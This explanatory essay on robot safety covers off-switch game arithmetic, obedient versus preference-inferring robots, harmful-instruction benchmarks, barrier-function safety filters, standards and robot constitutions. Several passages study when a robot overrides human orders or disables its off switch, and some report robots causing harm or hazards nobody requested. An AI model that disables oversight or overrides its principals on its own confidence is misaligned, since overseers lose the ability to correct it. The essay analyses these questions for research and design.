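Asking has the highest expected value because the owner's answer provides information the arm lacks. A random interruption doesn't provide that information. If power cuts stopped the arm 40% of the time, regardless of what the owner wanted, waiting to see whether one occurred would have an expected value of 0.6 × −2 = −1.2, which is worse than stopping.

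Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a person who makes no mistakes is always at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and disappears at 100% certainty. If the arm were 95% sure that the owner would approve, acting would be worth 8.5 and asking 9.5, so asking would add 1.

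### When the person can be wrong

If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case, asking is worth

0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 20 = 6 − 14e

Asking is still worth 4.6 when the owner is wrong 10% of the time. It becomes worse than stopping once the owner's error rate, e, exceeds about 0.43, when the answer is little better than a coin toss.

A more confident robot should tolerate less human error. For the arm that is 95% sure, asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, which beats acting only if e is below about 0.095. Overriding people makes sense if the robot's confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a robot that is confident because its software has overlooked something would also override people, since the arithmetic is the same.

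Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot would then be bad at choosing which action to propose. In the researchers' simulations, the resulting loss grew with the number of actions available. They recommend representing the robot's real uncertainty accurately, which is difficult if the software lacks a feature that matters.

Even a person who always reasons well may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the robot and the person see different things, the best plan can include acting without asking. Suppose the arm can sense that a cup's lid is sealed, but the owner can't see the lid from across the room and stops every cup that approaches the laptop. If the arm has no way to tell the owner about the lid, it does better to carry sealed cups straight across and ask only about open ones.

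The original game also assumes that the robot can learn about the reward only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, the robot might do better by disabling the switch, finding out what the person wants and then deciding for itself. The argument therefore supports deference only while the person is the best available guide to the reward.

### Following the order or the preference

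*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows each order literally with one that uses all the orders so far to infer what the person wants. It proves that if the person sometimes errs, a robot that makes the best possible inference does better on average than one that always obeys.

A robot that infers what its owner wants benefits from combining evidence from several orders. If the owner has a robot arm carry a cup around a laptop nine times and then, while distracted, orders it straight across, an obedient arm will comply, but an inferring arm can treat the tenth order as a mistake.

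In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the inferring robot earned more than the obedient one. It also followed fewer orders as it learned, until it followed only those that were best for the person. People who made more mistakes had more to gain in the end, but the robot took longer to learn from them because their orders were noisier evidence.

These gains depended on the software having the right features. When it lacked some features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and sometimes earned less than an obedient one. Irrelevant features were much less harmful. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still reached the maximum gain eventually.

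The coffee arm whose software counts only time shows why a missing feature is damaging. A negative weight on time favours the direct path and a positive weight favours the hundred-step tour of the room, so no weight makes the detour the single best choice. An arm that infers its owner's preferences would therefore ignore the order to take the detour, however often the owner repeated it, while an obedient arm would follow it.

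Milli and colleagues propose a trial period to catch this problem. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and after each one the software checks whether the weights inferred from that order alone would have led to the same action. If the robot has the right features, the actions nearly always match. If they often differ, the robot keeps obeying after the trial. In simulation, this check improved results when features were missing and didn't reduce long-run performance when they weren't. Like the method Bobu and colleagues developed for unexplained pushes, it stops the robot from learning something false, but it also makes the robot obey the person.

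These tests used only simulated people, whose mistakes followed the noisily rational model. The researchers conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience while their models of people remain unreliable. That is good advice when a person orders a robot to take a detour, but not when following the order could injure somebody.

### Harmful requests

In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested robots in 91 simulated household scenes where following an ordinary instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way. They also included 12 similar scenes with no hazard, to see whether a robot was being careful or just incapable. Twelve vision-language models controlled an arm by calling functions such as "pick" and "place", and eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) controlled it directly.

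When asked only whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve vision-language models recognised the danger in more than 87% of cases. When the models controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. GPT-6 Astra, for example, correctly judged that closing the microwave would endanger the cat. When it controlled the arm, it planned to avoid the cat but still hit it. In about half of the harmful episodes, the models' written comments never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

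A designer could therefore have the software check for risk as a separate step before the arm moves. The prompt in this test did not mention safety, so a robot with explicit safety instructions might refuse more often.

The VLAs almost never refused. They caused little harm, but only because they could rarely do the tasks. After training on demonstrations without hazards, three of them completed more of the safe tasks and also caused more harm. Training a VLA to be more capable doesn't teach it when to refuse, because the demonstrations contain no examples of refusing.

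Screening requests would not catch every danger. *OGAM* (2026) reports a test of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, on 87 generated instructions, almost all of them harmless. In 13 episodes, the robot created a hazard that nobody had requested. For instance, when told to put a rack in the stove, it turned the stove on and left it unattended.

A refusal also affects whether people will keep working with the robot. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) simulated a robot that could comply, refuse, ask for clarification or suggest something safer. Removing the option to comply with high-risk commands eliminated unsafe compliance, while some other safety methods made the robot refuse too often. People who rated written scenarios trusted refusals most when the robot offered an alternative, such as bringing a trolley instead of lifting an overloaded crate.

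### A filter between the command and the motors

Some limits should hold whatever the user requests or the policy outputs. Designers can enforce them with a *run-time safety filter*, software that checks each command just before it reaches the motors. The filter treats all commands alike, whether they result from a push, a slider, a sentence or a retrained network. The shields that van Waveren and colleagues built from users' suggestions worked similarly, but the designer writes the safety filter's rules and the user can't edit them.

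One common type uses a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. Suppose the gripper must stay at least 0.30 m from a person's face. If d is the distance in metres, the function is h = d − 0.30, the same kind of margin as in signal temporal logic. The filter limits how fast the gap may close:

closing speed ≤ αh

The constant α sets how early the arm slows down. With α = 2 per second, the filter works as follows:

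1. Sensors measure a distance of 0.50 m, so h is 0.20 m and the gap may close at up to 0.40 m/s.
2. The owner has turned up the speed, and the policy commands the arm to approach at 0.60 m/s.
3. The filter looks for the permitted command closest to this one. It reduces the approach to 0.40 m/s and leaves any sideways movement alone.
4. The filter repeats the check many times a second. At 0.40 m the limit is 0.20 m/s, and at 0.30 m it is zero.

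If the person leans in to 0.25 m, h becomes −0.05 and the arm must back away at 0.10 m/s or faster. The designer fixes the minimum distance and α, while the owner can still choose the route, the height of the cup and the speed elsewhere. The guarantee fails if the sensors misjudge the distance, or if someone moves towards the arm faster than it can retreat.

Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 has a simpler response, which Parada explains is to detect people nearby and, when someone comes too close, potentially trigger a safe stop. The stop depends on a learned model noticing the person. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that a similar feature in its robotics models "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, in which the model reasons about danger in general and lower-level systems handle physical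 risks such as collisions.

### What safety standards cover

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. Part 1 applies to robot makers, and Part 2 to the companies that install robots in workplaces. The new edition states many requirements that the old one only implied. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* gives the example of a safety factor for lifting that makers now have to meet. The revision also covers cybersecurity and robots that work alongside people, according to Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* (2025).

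Such a standard sets requirements for the machine and its surroundings, not for the details of each job. A factory worker could still choose which parts the robot sorts, or correct its grip, as long as the safeguards stay in place.

The coffee arm falls outside this standard because ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the text of Part 1, excludes consumer products and service robots used where the public has access. ISO has a separate standard for personal care robots and is revising it after 12 years. The proposed revision covers hazards, risk assessment and different uses but sets no limits or test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). A company making a home robot may therefore have to choose a figure like the 0.30 m above for itself.

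Cutting the power to a fixed arm usually makes it safer, but a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone. IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. ISO's planned standard for self-balancing industrial robots is a committee draft, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier taking part in the work.

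Europe's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that a review of five planned ISO texts on humanoids and legged robots had found none published. China has moved faster, and by October 2026 its regulators had approved six national standards for humanoids, including one on how the robots perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). A draft government plan calls for at least 100 by 2028, as Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports.

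### Robot constitutions

A *robot constitution* states rules in ordinary language, which the robot's language model receives as part of its prompt. Such rules cover more situations. A distance limit for people, for example, would not protect the cat by the microwave, and no designer could write a formula for every such case. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate these rules automatically. An image model edits a photo of an ordinary room to add a hazard, such as a small child next to the robot. Another model then writes instructions that would make the situation better or worse, along with rules against the ones that would make it worse. The software combines rules from many scenes into a constitution.

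The researchers tested constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of safety questions based on everyday scenes and hospital injury reports. In one scenario, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model has to decide whether this breaks a rule, and can cite the rule and suggest turning the stove off first. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with human raters 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or with none. One constitution's score rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after a model revised its rules to handle harder cases.

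A constitution fixes principles in advance but leaves their interpretation to a model, and its wording is easy to change. Rules need to suit local laws and cultures, so Sermanet and colleagues don't propose one constitution for every robot. A company would have to decide which rules an owner may edit. It could, for example, let the owner add "keep coffee away from electronics" but not delete the rule about unattended stoves.

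A written rule is much weaker than a filter, because the model can misapply it. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, extended the benchmark to video and to the physical limits of particular robots. Three leading models of the time identified the likely injury in written scenarios with an average accuracy of 92.3%, but did worse with video. In another test, the prompt stated a limit, such as a maximum weight of 20 kg, and the models had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. They broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases, though extra training on such problems helped.

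The next version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. It tests whether a model controlling a robot refuses forbidden tasks, triggers protective stops, keeps the VLA from attempting tasks it probably can't do, and asks for help when unsure, according to Google DeepMind's *Evals*. *ARC* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't certify a whole system or determine what a specific robot is allowed to do at a specific site.

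### When users disagree

CIRL and the off-switch game each involve one person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending CIRL to groups whose members want different things as future work. In the studies of pushes, sentences and sliders described earlier, one person corrected a robot at a time, so they provide little evidence about conflicts in a shared home.

Averaging people's preferences may not produce a compromise. Suppose one partner's laptop weight is −2 and the other's is 0. The average of −1 is too weak to make the arm take the detour, so it crosses the laptop on every trip, as the second partner wants. If the first partner exaggerates and teaches the arm a weight of −3, the average becomes −1.5 and the arm always takes the detour, so averaging gives people a reason to exaggerate.

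If the software doesn't distinguish between two people, it will treat their opposite corrections as coming from one unreliable person. A method that estimates reliability might then learn little from either of them. Recognising who gave each correction would let the arm use one partner's settings for that partner's coffee, but the laptop may belong to the other partner, so someone still has to decide whose wishes count.

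Whether a robot should follow a correction sometimes depends on the person's role. Milli and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident. Constitutions don't remove disagreement about what a robot should do. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that people differ over what is desirable, and they decided the benchmark's answers by vote. A robot with a high score could therefore often seem wrong to someone in the minority.

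### The work of watching a robot

In the off-switch game, asking costs nothing and the person always answers. People who supervise robots have to pay attention, and they miss things. With the error rates that Wang, Wang and colleagues found for the less reliable shape-placing arm (11% of mistakes missed, 2% of successes interrupted), asking in the laptop example would be worth

0.6 × 0.98 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.11 × 20 = 5.0

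This is not far below the ideal value of 6, but the participants in that experiment had nothing else to do. An owner in the next room would miss everything. If the arm then treated silence as permission, the value would fall to −2, the same as acting without asking. Waiting for an explicit yes would at worst delay the coffee.

Frequent questions also burden the owner. When the arm is 95% sure and the owner errs 5% of the time, asking is worth about 0.5 more than acting. If the burden of an interruption is greater than that, the arm should go ahead. When the arm is only 60% sure, asking the same owner is worth 5.3 more than stopping, so the interruption is much easier to justify. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses how the burden of communicating changes the best strategy. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting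 and asking to a series of decisions.

Software could do some of the watching. Jindal and colleagues showed models short videos of accidents and asked for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from people's by 0.75 seconds on average, and were within half a second of them in 56% of the videos. In 0.75 seconds, an arm moving at 0.40 m/s travels 0.30 m, the entire safety distance in the filter example.
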